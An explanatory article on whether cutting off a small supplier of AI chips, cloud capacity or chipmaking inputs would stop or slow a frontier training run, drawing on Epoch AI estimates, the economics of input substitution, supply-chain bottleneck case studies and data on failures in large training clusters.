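# Would cutting off a small supplier of computing power stop or slow a frontier AI training run?

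## How a frontier training run gets its computing power

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is made in a training run, a long computation in which a program feeds large amounts of text and other data through the model in batches. After each batch, the program adjusts the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine the model's output. A frontier training run trains one of the most capable models of its time and uses tens of thousands of specialised AI chips or more. The computing power ("compute") reaches the developer through chip designers, factories, data-centre operators and cloud companies. Some of these suppliers provide half of what a developer uses, others a few percent. A developer may lose any of them because a government forbids a sale, or because the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses a customer. Whether losing a small supplier would stop or slow a run depends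 first on what the run uses and who provides it.

### What a run consumes

Engineers measure training in operations, meaning single additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or a fragment of one). Meta's Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By that rule, the training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

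How long such a job takes follows from a simple product:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers and about half as many on the sixteen-bit numbers common in training. No large run sustains this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A realistic rate is 40 percent of the peak. On these assumptions, 16,000 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish the job in about 70 days, compared with about 3,000 years for a single H100.

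Developers also need many chips because a model this size does not fit in the memory of one. Its parameters take up around 800 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, ten times the memory of an H100, and training needs several times more for intermediate results. Developers therefore split both the model and the data across the cluster, and the chips exchange results at every step. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* explains that training large models takes thousands of chips joined by very fast links, whereas inference (running a finished model for its users) can be spread over several smaller sites. The 20 to 30 megawatt sites that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for in September 2026 would each hold the equivalent of very roughly 20,000 to 30,000 H100s, at the efficiency of late-2025 fleets. That would have been enough for Meta's 2024 run, but by 2026 such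 a site mostly helps to serve customers.

Developers' fleets mix chips of different makes, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of eight-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and one Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI cautions that the unit does not perfectly reflect differences in real performance, which vary with the workload. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal in training.

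H100-equivalents measure computing speed, and operations measure an amount of work. Losing a supplier reduces the speed at which a run can do its planned work. Suppose the supplier provided a share *s* of the run's chips and leaves on the first day. The developer can keep the planned number of operations and let the run *slow*, which multiplies its length by 1/(1 − *s*). A loss of 5 percent would turn 70 days into just under 74. Or the developer can keep the deadline and let the run *shrink* to 95 percent of the planned operations. If the supplier leaves halfway through, either effect is about half as large. The run *stops* only if the remaining machines cannot carry on, or if the supplier provided something that every machine needs. The estimates for slowing and shrinking assume that the remaining chips can take over the work without losing efficiency, which is a separate engineering question.

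### The layers of supply

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make most of the leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a packaging step that joins memory and processor on a common base. The chain has little spare capacity. Customers had already contracted more than 75 percent of Micron's deliveries for its 2027 fiscal year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for moving data between machines, had filled nearly all of its capacity for 2027.

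Chip design is less concentrated than fabrication, though Nvidia still dominates it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million that all the major designers had sold. Google's TPU chips account for almost 4 million, and Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei supply most of the rest. OpenAI is also designing a chip with Broadcom, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips* describes a plan for 10 gigawatts of this hardware between late 2026 and 2029.

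Chips need buildings and electricity, and the industry measures both in gigawatts. At the end of 2025, a gigawatt of computing equipment held about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Developers usually lease data centres too. OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has begun a programme in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute inside them.

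OpenAI and Anthropic still get most of their compute through cloud companies, which own the chips and rent them out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All of the five except Meta are major cloud companies. Specialised AI clouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and TensorWave, are smaller, and they include many of the companies that could be called a "small supplier".

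The last layer, software and services, consists of the programs that translate a model into instructions for a particular chip, the tools that schedule jobs and restart them after a fault, maintenance, and training data. Some of it comes from the chip designers and some from the developers themselves. A supplier in this layer provides no H100-equivalents, so its share of compute is zero even if a run depends heavily on it. The same is true of ASML.

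### Who has how much

Developers seldom publish the size of their chip fleets. The best public figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the compute five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Its ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a simulation that repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs at random.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
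|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is well supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year, gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less well supported because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power fed Trainium2 chips and arrives at 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt.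 The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Late growth and cheaper chips could explain part of the gap. For Google and Meta, it is hard to estimate how much of the company's computing power goes to its AI lab. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and the estimate assigns 46 percent of them to DeepMind, with a plausible range from a third to two-thirds.

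The five labs together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but their share depends on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the lag is one quarter, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running, and the labs had 38 percent of them. If the lag is two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million, and the labs' share rises to 51 percent.

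These totals go out of date quickly. In May 2026, some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. A supplier with 100 megawatts would have provided about 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but would provide 2 percent or less of a fleet that size. A supplier's share of the fleet can also differ from its share of a training run, because developers also use the fleet for research and to serve users. A cloud company with 3 percent of a developer's compute might host none of the next training run, or a large part of it.

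### Who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Both companies added suppliers during 2026.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had promised its suppliers more than $730 billion. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site, lists about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $22 billion for CoreWeave and $20 billion for the chip designer Cerebras. Many of these sums are upper limits, so they show each supplier's share better than the amount it will receive. CoreWeave and Cerebras each account for about 3 percent of the total. Another small supplier, TensorWave, will provide 457 megawatts of AMD chips, the first of them in early 2027, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует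 у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. OpenAI has also rented Google's TPUs since 2025 and planned to deploy its own chip by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). It now intends to buy TPUs outright, but the terms were still open at the end of October, when The Straits Times published *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026).

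Anthropic's suppliers are better documented because the company filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. The amounts below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The shares are those amounts divided by a total of about $795 billion, using the midpoint where the filing gives a range.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount ($ billion) | Share of total |
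|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs (leases) | about 161 | 20% |
| Google and other TPU providers, 2028–2031 | Google TPUs | 125–150 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to 120.5 | 15% |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least 114.5 | 14% |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least 110 | 14% |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least 44.9 | 6% |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to 44.6 | 6% |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about 41.3 | 5% |
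| AMD | AMD | over 20 | 3% |

The table's percentages are shares of promised spending, and they are a poor guide to the machines running on a given day because the table mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates for contracts that end between 2029 and 2036. They do show that a supplier's share depends heavily on whether we count the companies that rent out chips or the companies that design them. Nscale and Lambda each account for only 5 or 6 percent of Anthropic's total, but both rent out Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's designs account for nearly a third. Google's designs, sold through several companies, account for about half. Cutting off Lambda would therefore be very different from cutting off Nvidia, although both would remove some of the same machines.

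Spending is also a poor guide to a supplier's role. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" when it signed its Amazon contract in April 2026. Yet its minimum commitment to Google is larger and runs over fewer years. In its filing, Anthropic describes all this capacity as "a single, fungible pool", in which software directs work to whichever chips suit it. But the analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, thinks moving between chip types remains difficult, especially for training. Anthropic also warns investors that reliance on a limited number of partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare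 deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

### The argument that a small supplier hardly matters

When supplier lists are this long, it is natural to infer that losing a supplier near the bottom would change little. This inference has five premises.

1. The supplier's share is small. It provides a few percent of the compute that the developer has, or that the run uses.
2. Losing the supplier costs no more than that share. The other machines go on working as before.
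3. The developer can replace most of the lost compute in time to help the run.
4. A small loss of compute costs little capability, so the finished model is almost as good as the one the developer planned.
5. Risk changes no more than capability does. A model that is almost as capable is almost as dangerous, or almost as safe.

Restricting the supplier therefore hardly matters, either as a way to hold a developer back or as a reason to worry that it would fall behind.

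Suppose a supplier provides 5 percent of a run's chips, and the developer can replace 60 percent of what it loses if that supplier is cut off. The run is then short of 2 percent of its compute, and a 70-day run ends about a day and a half late. This small delay depends on both assumptions, and a small share does not guarantee that the developer can replace what it loses. The example describes a *marginal supplier*, whose contribution others can replace at a modest extra cost. A *bottleneck supplier* may account for just as small a share of the compute or of the bill, but it provides something that the rest of production needs and cannot soon get elsewhere.

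## Small suppliers that can be replaced and small suppliers that cannot

The argument assumes that a small supplier has a small share, and that losing it does harm at most in proportion to that share. Testing the first assumption requires choosing which total to measure the share against, and testing the second requires asking how well everything else works without the supplier.

### A small share of what?

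Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, with its main campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with the computing power of 470,000 H100s. That share may be small or large, depending on the total it is compared with.

| Total | Size | Share held by the Indiana campus |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | 2.4% |
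| AI chips in operation, if installation takes one quarter | 16 million H100-equivalents | 2.9% |
| AI chips in operation, if installation takes two quarters | 12 million H100-equivalents | 3.9% |
| Anthropic's fleet | 1.19 million H100-equivalents | 39% |
| Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 | 1.4 million chips | about 50% |

If Anthropic replaced the whole campus, other users would have to give up an amount of computing power equal to the campus's share of the world's compute. Until then, Anthropic would have to drop some of its own work, in proportion to the campus's share of its fleet. Epoch AI's range for the fleet puts that share anywhere between 27 and 56 percent. Even 27 percent is several times the campus's share of any world total.

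A supplier's share of a training run is its share of the chips the run uses, and the Indiana campus could provide all of them or none. The share also depends on whether the "supplier" is a site or a company. Amazon has another campus in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which Anthropic probably also uses, so Amazon as a company had a larger share of the fleet than the Indiana campus alone. A supplier with 3 percent of the world market can therefore be the main supplier of a particular run, so it counts as small here only if it provides a small share of that run's chips.

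### How much goes missing with a given share

Suppose two suppliers each receive 5 percent of what a developer spends on a run. One is a marginal supplier, which rents out chips that many other companies also offer. If it withdraws, the developer has 5 percent fewer chips. The other is a bottleneck supplier, which makes all the network switches that connect the chips. If it withdraws before delivery, the developer has spent the other 95 percent on chips that cannot exchange results, so the run cannot start.

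Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is very high, the inputs are interchangeable. If it is zero, production needs them in fixed proportions, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Economists call this the Leontief case, after Wassily Leontief, who built his models of the economy on fixed proportions. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, covers the whole range:

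Y = [ s · x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) · z^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, x is the quantity of the input that becomes scarce, z is the quantity of everything else, s is the scarce input's share of total cost, and σ is the elasticity. Before the cut, Y, x and z all equal 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes x^s · z^(1−s). When σ is 0, output equals the smaller of x and z.

At an elasticity of 0.1, halving an input with a 5 percent cost share reduces output by about 31 percent if everything else is unchanged. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is −9, and one-half raised to the power −9 is 512, so the bracket becomes 0.05 × 512 + 0.95 = 26.55. Raising this to the power −1/9 gives 0.69, the fraction of output that remains. The table gives the results for other elasticities and cuts.

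| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if the input falls by 10% | Output lost if it falls by half | Output lost if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 13% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 31% | 100% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10% | 50% | 100% |

A 10 percent cut reduces output by less than 1 percent in every row except the last, so it is hard to predict the effect of a large shortage from experience of small ones. An input may seem dispensable for years before a deeper cut reduces output by a third.

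The table describes the loss of an entire input, such as memory or network equipment, but a single supplier usually provides only part of one. Losing a supplier that provides 10 percent of an input puts the buyer in the first column, while losing one that provides all of it puts the buyer in the last. In the last column, the input's small share of the cost no longer limits the damage. To estimate the damage, we need two facts that are not in the bill: how much of the input the supplier provides, and how well production can do with less of it.

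### Why economists start from shares

There is nevertheless a good theoretical reason to start from a supplier's share. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to the producer's sales:

percentage change in output = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

In a competitive market, buyers pay for an input what its last unit adds to output. Spending on an input therefore measures how strongly output depends on it, near the present mix of inputs. Buyers have also adjusted this mix so that shifting a little money from one input to another gains or loses almost nothing. As a result, the effect of a small shock to a producer depends only on its share of sales, whatever it makes. If a producer whose sales equal 4 percent of GDP becomes 1 percent less productive,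 the economy's output falls by 0.04 percent.

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, exact only for very small changes, and it does not account for how a producer's share changes as a shock grows. This gives odd results for large shocks. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity producers, whose sales were each about 4 percent of US GDP. By the theorem, losing much of the electricity supply should hurt no more than losing the same part of Walmart. But when the elasticity is below 1, a scarce input's price rises faster than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a growing share of their money on it, and each further unit lost does more damage. In the example above, halving the input at an elasticity of 0.1 would raise its share of cost from 5 percent to 96 percent.

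Baqaee and Farhi add a second-order term to Hulten's rule that captures part of this effect. In the same example, it raises the predicted loss from 3.4 percent to about 13 percent, compared with 31 percent under the full formula. They also applied the correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s, using the observed rise in oil's share of spending, and it raised the estimated loss of world output from 0.23 to 0.61 percent.

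The damage also depends on whether workers and equipment can move to where the shortage is. Suppose an industry with a 5 percent share becomes half as productive in Baqaee and Farhi's simplest model, again with an elasticity of 0.1. Total output falls by 31 percent if nobody can change jobs, but by only 4.6 percent if labour moves freely into the damaged industry and makes up part of the shortfall. Losing an input with poor substitutes can therefore be tolerable if other producers can soon make more of it.

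This is why the time available to adjust matters so much. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, compare the short run, when nobody can find another supplier or change prices, with the long run, when everyone has adjusted. Their example is a 5 percent shortfall in integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion. In the long run, the circuits become about 5 percent more expensive to produce, which costs the economy around $25 billion. In the short run, manufacturers make 5 percent fewer of the products that contain the circuits. Those products are normally worth about $5 trillion in total, so the loss is around $250 billion, ten times as much.

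The larger figure is an upper limit. Output falls that far if the shock hits every producer of the input and all its users need it in the same way. A manufacturer with several sources loses less. Prices also adjust after a while, so the scarce goods go to the buyers who value them most and the loss ends up between the two figures. Financial trouble can make the loss larger. *Rigidity and default in production networks*, a 2026 paper, models firms that cannot adjust quickly and go bankrupt, so that a shock in one industry spreads through a chain of defaults. In this model too, Hulten's theorem holds in the long run but not in the short run.

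### An earthquake, a gas cut-off and a missing transistor

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and took until July to recover. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) treats this as a natural experiment, because the shock was large, unexpected and directly affected only one country. It studies firms in the United States that imported parts from Japan, matching US Census Bureau records of who owned each firm with customs records of its shipments. Monthly data on production were scarce, so it uses data on shipments of inputs and output instead.

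After the earthquake, the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which relied most on Japanese parts, immediately cut their output roughly one-for-one with the fall in their imports. Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between different materials, and of only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's labour and capital. Idle workers and machines could therefore do almost nothing to make up for missing parts. Other firms that bought from Japan were more flexible, with elasticities between materials of 0.42 to 0.62. Boehm and colleagues warn that such estimates are specific to a time horizon and kind of shock. Elliott and Jackson cite two studies that support this warning. One found inputs hard to replace within a quarter, and the other, on the same earthquake, found them weak substitutes for each other within a year.

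German gas is the best-known opposing case. Germany had been getting about half of its gas from Russia, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, many business leaders expected an immediate end to Russian energy imports to cause an economic collapse. In March 2022, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues forecast that it would reduce GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. They ran their models with several elasticities of substitution to represent shorter and longer periods of adjustment. The constant-elasticity formula can produce a loss of this size. If an input makes up 1 percent of costs and falls by 30 percent, an elasticity of 0.1 gives an output loss of 2.3 percent.

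Russia ended its pipeline deliveries at the end of August 2022. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany cut its gas use by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less, and other countries replaced much of the Russian supply. Some chemical companies made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and bought it abroad instead. The economy shrank only slightly that winter. Moll and Schularick had helped to write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work, but the economy clearly did not collapse. The result is weaker evidence about a sudden stop, because Germany had about five months between the forecast and the cut-off, in which it filled its gas stores and arranged other imports, and the winter was mild.

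Carmakers had much less time in the autumn of 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple diodes and transistors, many costing a few cents. At the end of September, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company. A few days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of its chips. By the end of October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico and reduced production in the United States and Canada, while other carmakers searched for parts. Shipments resumed in November after China granted exemptions.

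Nexperia's parts made up a negligible share of the cost of a car. Other companies made similar parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve a new component before using it, which can take months. Elliott and Jackson use almost the same example to explain why standard economic models miss short-run losses. In these models, a scarce chip becomes more expensive and the price of the car hardly changes, but in reality the factory uses up its stock of chips and then stops production.

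These cases differ mainly in whether the buyer could get a standard product from someone else and had time to arrange it. Gas from Norway burns like gas from Russia, but a part designed into a particular machine is much harder to replace, even if it costs six cents. Baqaee and Farhi similarly distinguish between firms within an industry, which mostly substitute for each other, and industries, which mostly depend on each other. By this reasoning, a small cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips should be a marginal supplier as long as others have the same chips available. Switching to a different type of chip requires more engineering work. The other layers of chip production cannot replace an entire layer, such as memory.

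### The bottlenecks in chipmaking

Developers often spread their contracts over many cloud companies, but those companies' chips come from the same few factories. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each participant's percentage share and adds the results. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

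| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

A supplier can have a high score without being a bottleneck for a run under way. The run uses chips already installed in a data centre, which keep working even if the factory that made them closes. Epoch AI estimates that another 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were finished and on their way to data centres at the end of 2025. If all chip production had stopped then, installing those chips could still have expanded the operating fleet by between a quarter and two-thirds. Losing a bottleneck in chipmaking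 therefore takes effect only after a delay, which varies by layer.

#### Lithography

If ASML stopped delivering its extreme-ultraviolet machines, chipmakers would keep using the ones they have, so the halt would first limit new factories waiting for equipment. Existing factories would go on producing for years if ASML continued to provide spare parts and maintenance. If it stopped these too, machines would begin to fail and output would fall sooner.

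China's experience suggests how long a replacement takes. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of the country since 2019, and in 2026 Chinese chipmakers still had no commercial equivalent despite years of investment. They do produce AI chips with older lithography machines, but these have to expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and produces more defective chips. The elasticity is therefore not quite zero. Losing ASML would not affect a current training run. It would hold back runs several years later, and also those in the next year or two if maintenance of existing machines ended too.

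#### Leading-edge fabrication

Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan comes from a 2021 study, so it leaves out the advanced chips that TSMC has since begun to make in Arizona. Taiwan still dominates, and manufacturers elsewhere have little free capacity. *Sold Out*, a newsletter of July 2026, reports that TSMC had committed all its 3-nanometre production through 2026. Samsung, its nearest rival for outside customers, had filled its 4-nanometre lines through 2027 and was rationing some processes.

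A chip is also designed for a particular factory's process. Moving a design from TSMC to Samsung means redesigning and testing much of it, which takes a year or more even if Samsung has spare capacity. Building a new factory takes longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. If TSMC's Taiwanese factories stopped, the chips already in packaging, shipping and installation would keep deliveries going for some months. After that, every large developer's fleet would grow much more slowly, whichever company designs its chips.

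If fabrication became scarcer, AI companies could probably outbid many phone makers for the remaining capacity. This is the partial recovery that Elliott and Jackson expect in the medium run. AI and other high-performance computing already accounted for 66 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and demand at Samsung is moving from phone processors to AI chips, according to the same newsletter. Outbidding other customers works after a moderate loss of capacity, but not after the loss of nearly all of it.

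#### High-bandwidth memory

The largest of the three memory producers has about 57 percent of the market, and the index of 4,174 implies roughly a fifth for each of the other two. Once engineers have settled a processor's design, each processor needs a fixed amount of this memory, so the elasticity is close to zero. If one of the smaller producers dropped out and nobody had stocks, the industry could build about a fifth fewer AI chips.

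The loss would last until the other two memory suppliers had expanded, since they sell most of their output in advance. Expanding requires clean rooms and machines that take a year or more to set up, and each chip designer has to approve a supplier's memory for its own product. Designers could reduce the effect by putting less memory on each chip, but the chips would perform somewhat worse. A current run would continue because its machines already have their memory, but the chips for a run planned a year later would arrive late or in smaller numbers.

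#### Advanced packaging

TSMC does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins processors to their memory. Every high-end AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell to data centres goes through TSMC's version, called CoWoS. According to *Sold Out*, by July TSMC had sold its CoWoS capacity through the end of 2026, so customers who ordered that month had to wait until 2027.

If packaging failed, finished processors and memory would pile up in warehouses. The shortage would reach data centres faster than one in fabrication or lithography, because only assembly, shipping and installation come after packaging. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is first used one and a half to six months after it is sold, so a 70-day training run would often finish before the shortage reached data centres. Other companies offer similar packaging, and a new packaging line costs less than a leading-edge factory. But by the newsletter's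 estimate, getting a line approved takes nearly as long as building a factory. Losing a packaging supplier would mainly affect runs due to start within a few months that still lacked some of their hardware.

#### Gallium

The metal gallium costs so little per device that a large price rise would barely affect an AI company's bill. Akimitsu explains that if an input makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by about 0.1 percent. A shortage could do harm, however, if buyers could not get the metal at any price. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It introduced export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and prices outside China then rose sharply.

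AI chip production continued despite China's ban on gallium exports, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The ban was a mild test, since it covered exports to only one country and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Gallium also matters less to the processor itself, which is made of silicon, than to power supplies and the lasers in optical links. World production is under a thousand tonnes a year, so a manufacturer that buys before a shortage can store several years' supply in a small building. Producers outside China could also recover gallium as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, because China's dominance comes from its refining capacity, not its geology. A complete and lasting Chinese ban on exports to all countries would still be serious for anyone without stocks, because it would delay new equipment, but it would not affect a training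 run in progress.

### What a loss in chipmaking does to later runs

Developers depend on new chips far more than companies in a mature industry do, because they plan to own or rent several times as many within a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, and the world's about threefold. If a packaging failure stopped all new deliveries for three months and growth then resumed at its old pace, a fleet that was meant to quadruple each year would be 29 percent smaller than planned, and one that was meant to triple would be 24 percent smaller. After a six-month stop, the shortfalls would be 50 and 42 percent. The developer would keep all its existing chips but would have to slow or shrink its next large run.

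These figures assume that the shortage affects everyone equally. A developer with firm delivery contracts, or more money than its competitors, would lose less, and others would lose more. The figures also assume that a whole layer of the supply chain fails. Losing a producer with a fifth of the memory market would reduce new deliveries by roughly a fifth as much, even if nobody replaced its output.

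It is not always obvious which small suppliers cannot be replaced. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships between about 9,700 organisations, partly to find chokepoints where a local failure can become a general one. They caution that the data omit private contracts and best cover the large model developers. The makers of cheap, specialised parts are often several steps away from those developers. In 2025, carmakers knew their direct suppliers well, but many still had to find out which of their components contained a Nexperia transistor.

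## Whether a training run can carry on with fewer or different machines

A training run loses machines at once if a cloud company switches them off, whereas a failure in chipmaking leaves the run's existing machines in place. The argument that a small supplier hardly matters assumes that the remaining machines will keep working and that the developer can soon replace the lost ones. Whether these assumptions are true depends on how the training software divides the work among chips.

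### How the chips share the work

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all the chips finish one step before any of them starts the next. *FailBench* (2026) describes how engineers divide both the model and its training data among the chips. They split each copy of the model across a group of chips. Each chip may hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next chip, or several chips may share the arithmetic of a single layer. Many recent models also contain hundreds of specialised parts called experts, only a few of which process any given token, and engineers place different experts on different chips. A group of chips that holds a complete copy of the model is called a replica. Engineers build many replicas and give each one a different part of the data.

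A training step goes as follows:

1. Each replica takes its part of the current batch and predicts the next token at every position in the text.
2. It compares the predictions with the real text and calculates a gradient, which shows for each parameter how a small change would affect the error.
3. The replicas exchange their gradients and add them up.
4. Every replica makes the same adjustment to its parameters, so all the copies are identical again.

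*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained on about 98,000 chips in this way, with steps taking about 20 seconds on average. Every replica must contribute to the exchange of gradients, and a replica can contribute only if all of its chips work, so one broken chip stops all the others. The software that connects the chips also usually can't change the list of participants once the job has started, so engineers have to restart the job instead of removing the broken chip and continuing.

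The restarted job resumes from the last checkpoint, which the software saves regularly. A checkpoint contains the parameters, the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter, and the position in the training data. After a failure, the software finds the faulty machine, replaces it with a spare, reconnects the chips, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Meta's system writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

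If the only checkpoints are in the withdrawing supplier's data centre, the developer could lose the whole run, even if most of its chips are elsewhere. The developer can easily prevent this by copying checkpoints to another site. A checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes for a model with two trillion parameters. A 100-gigabit-per-second line can copy that in less than 40 minutes.

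### How often machines fail

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours (*MoFa*, 2025). A more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips per server. The newer job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

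Larger clusters fail more often, and Meta's largest cluster also failed more often per chip. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, whereas the failure rate of the 32,000-chip job would predict one every 50 minutes at that size. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours as the typical time between failures of a single chip, which also implies a failure about every 50 to 60 minutes in a cluster of 100,000.

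Recovery also takes longer with more chips. Connecting 16,000 chips took Meta 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. With other delays, a restart with 98,000 chips took up to 10 minutes, which left as little as 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent.

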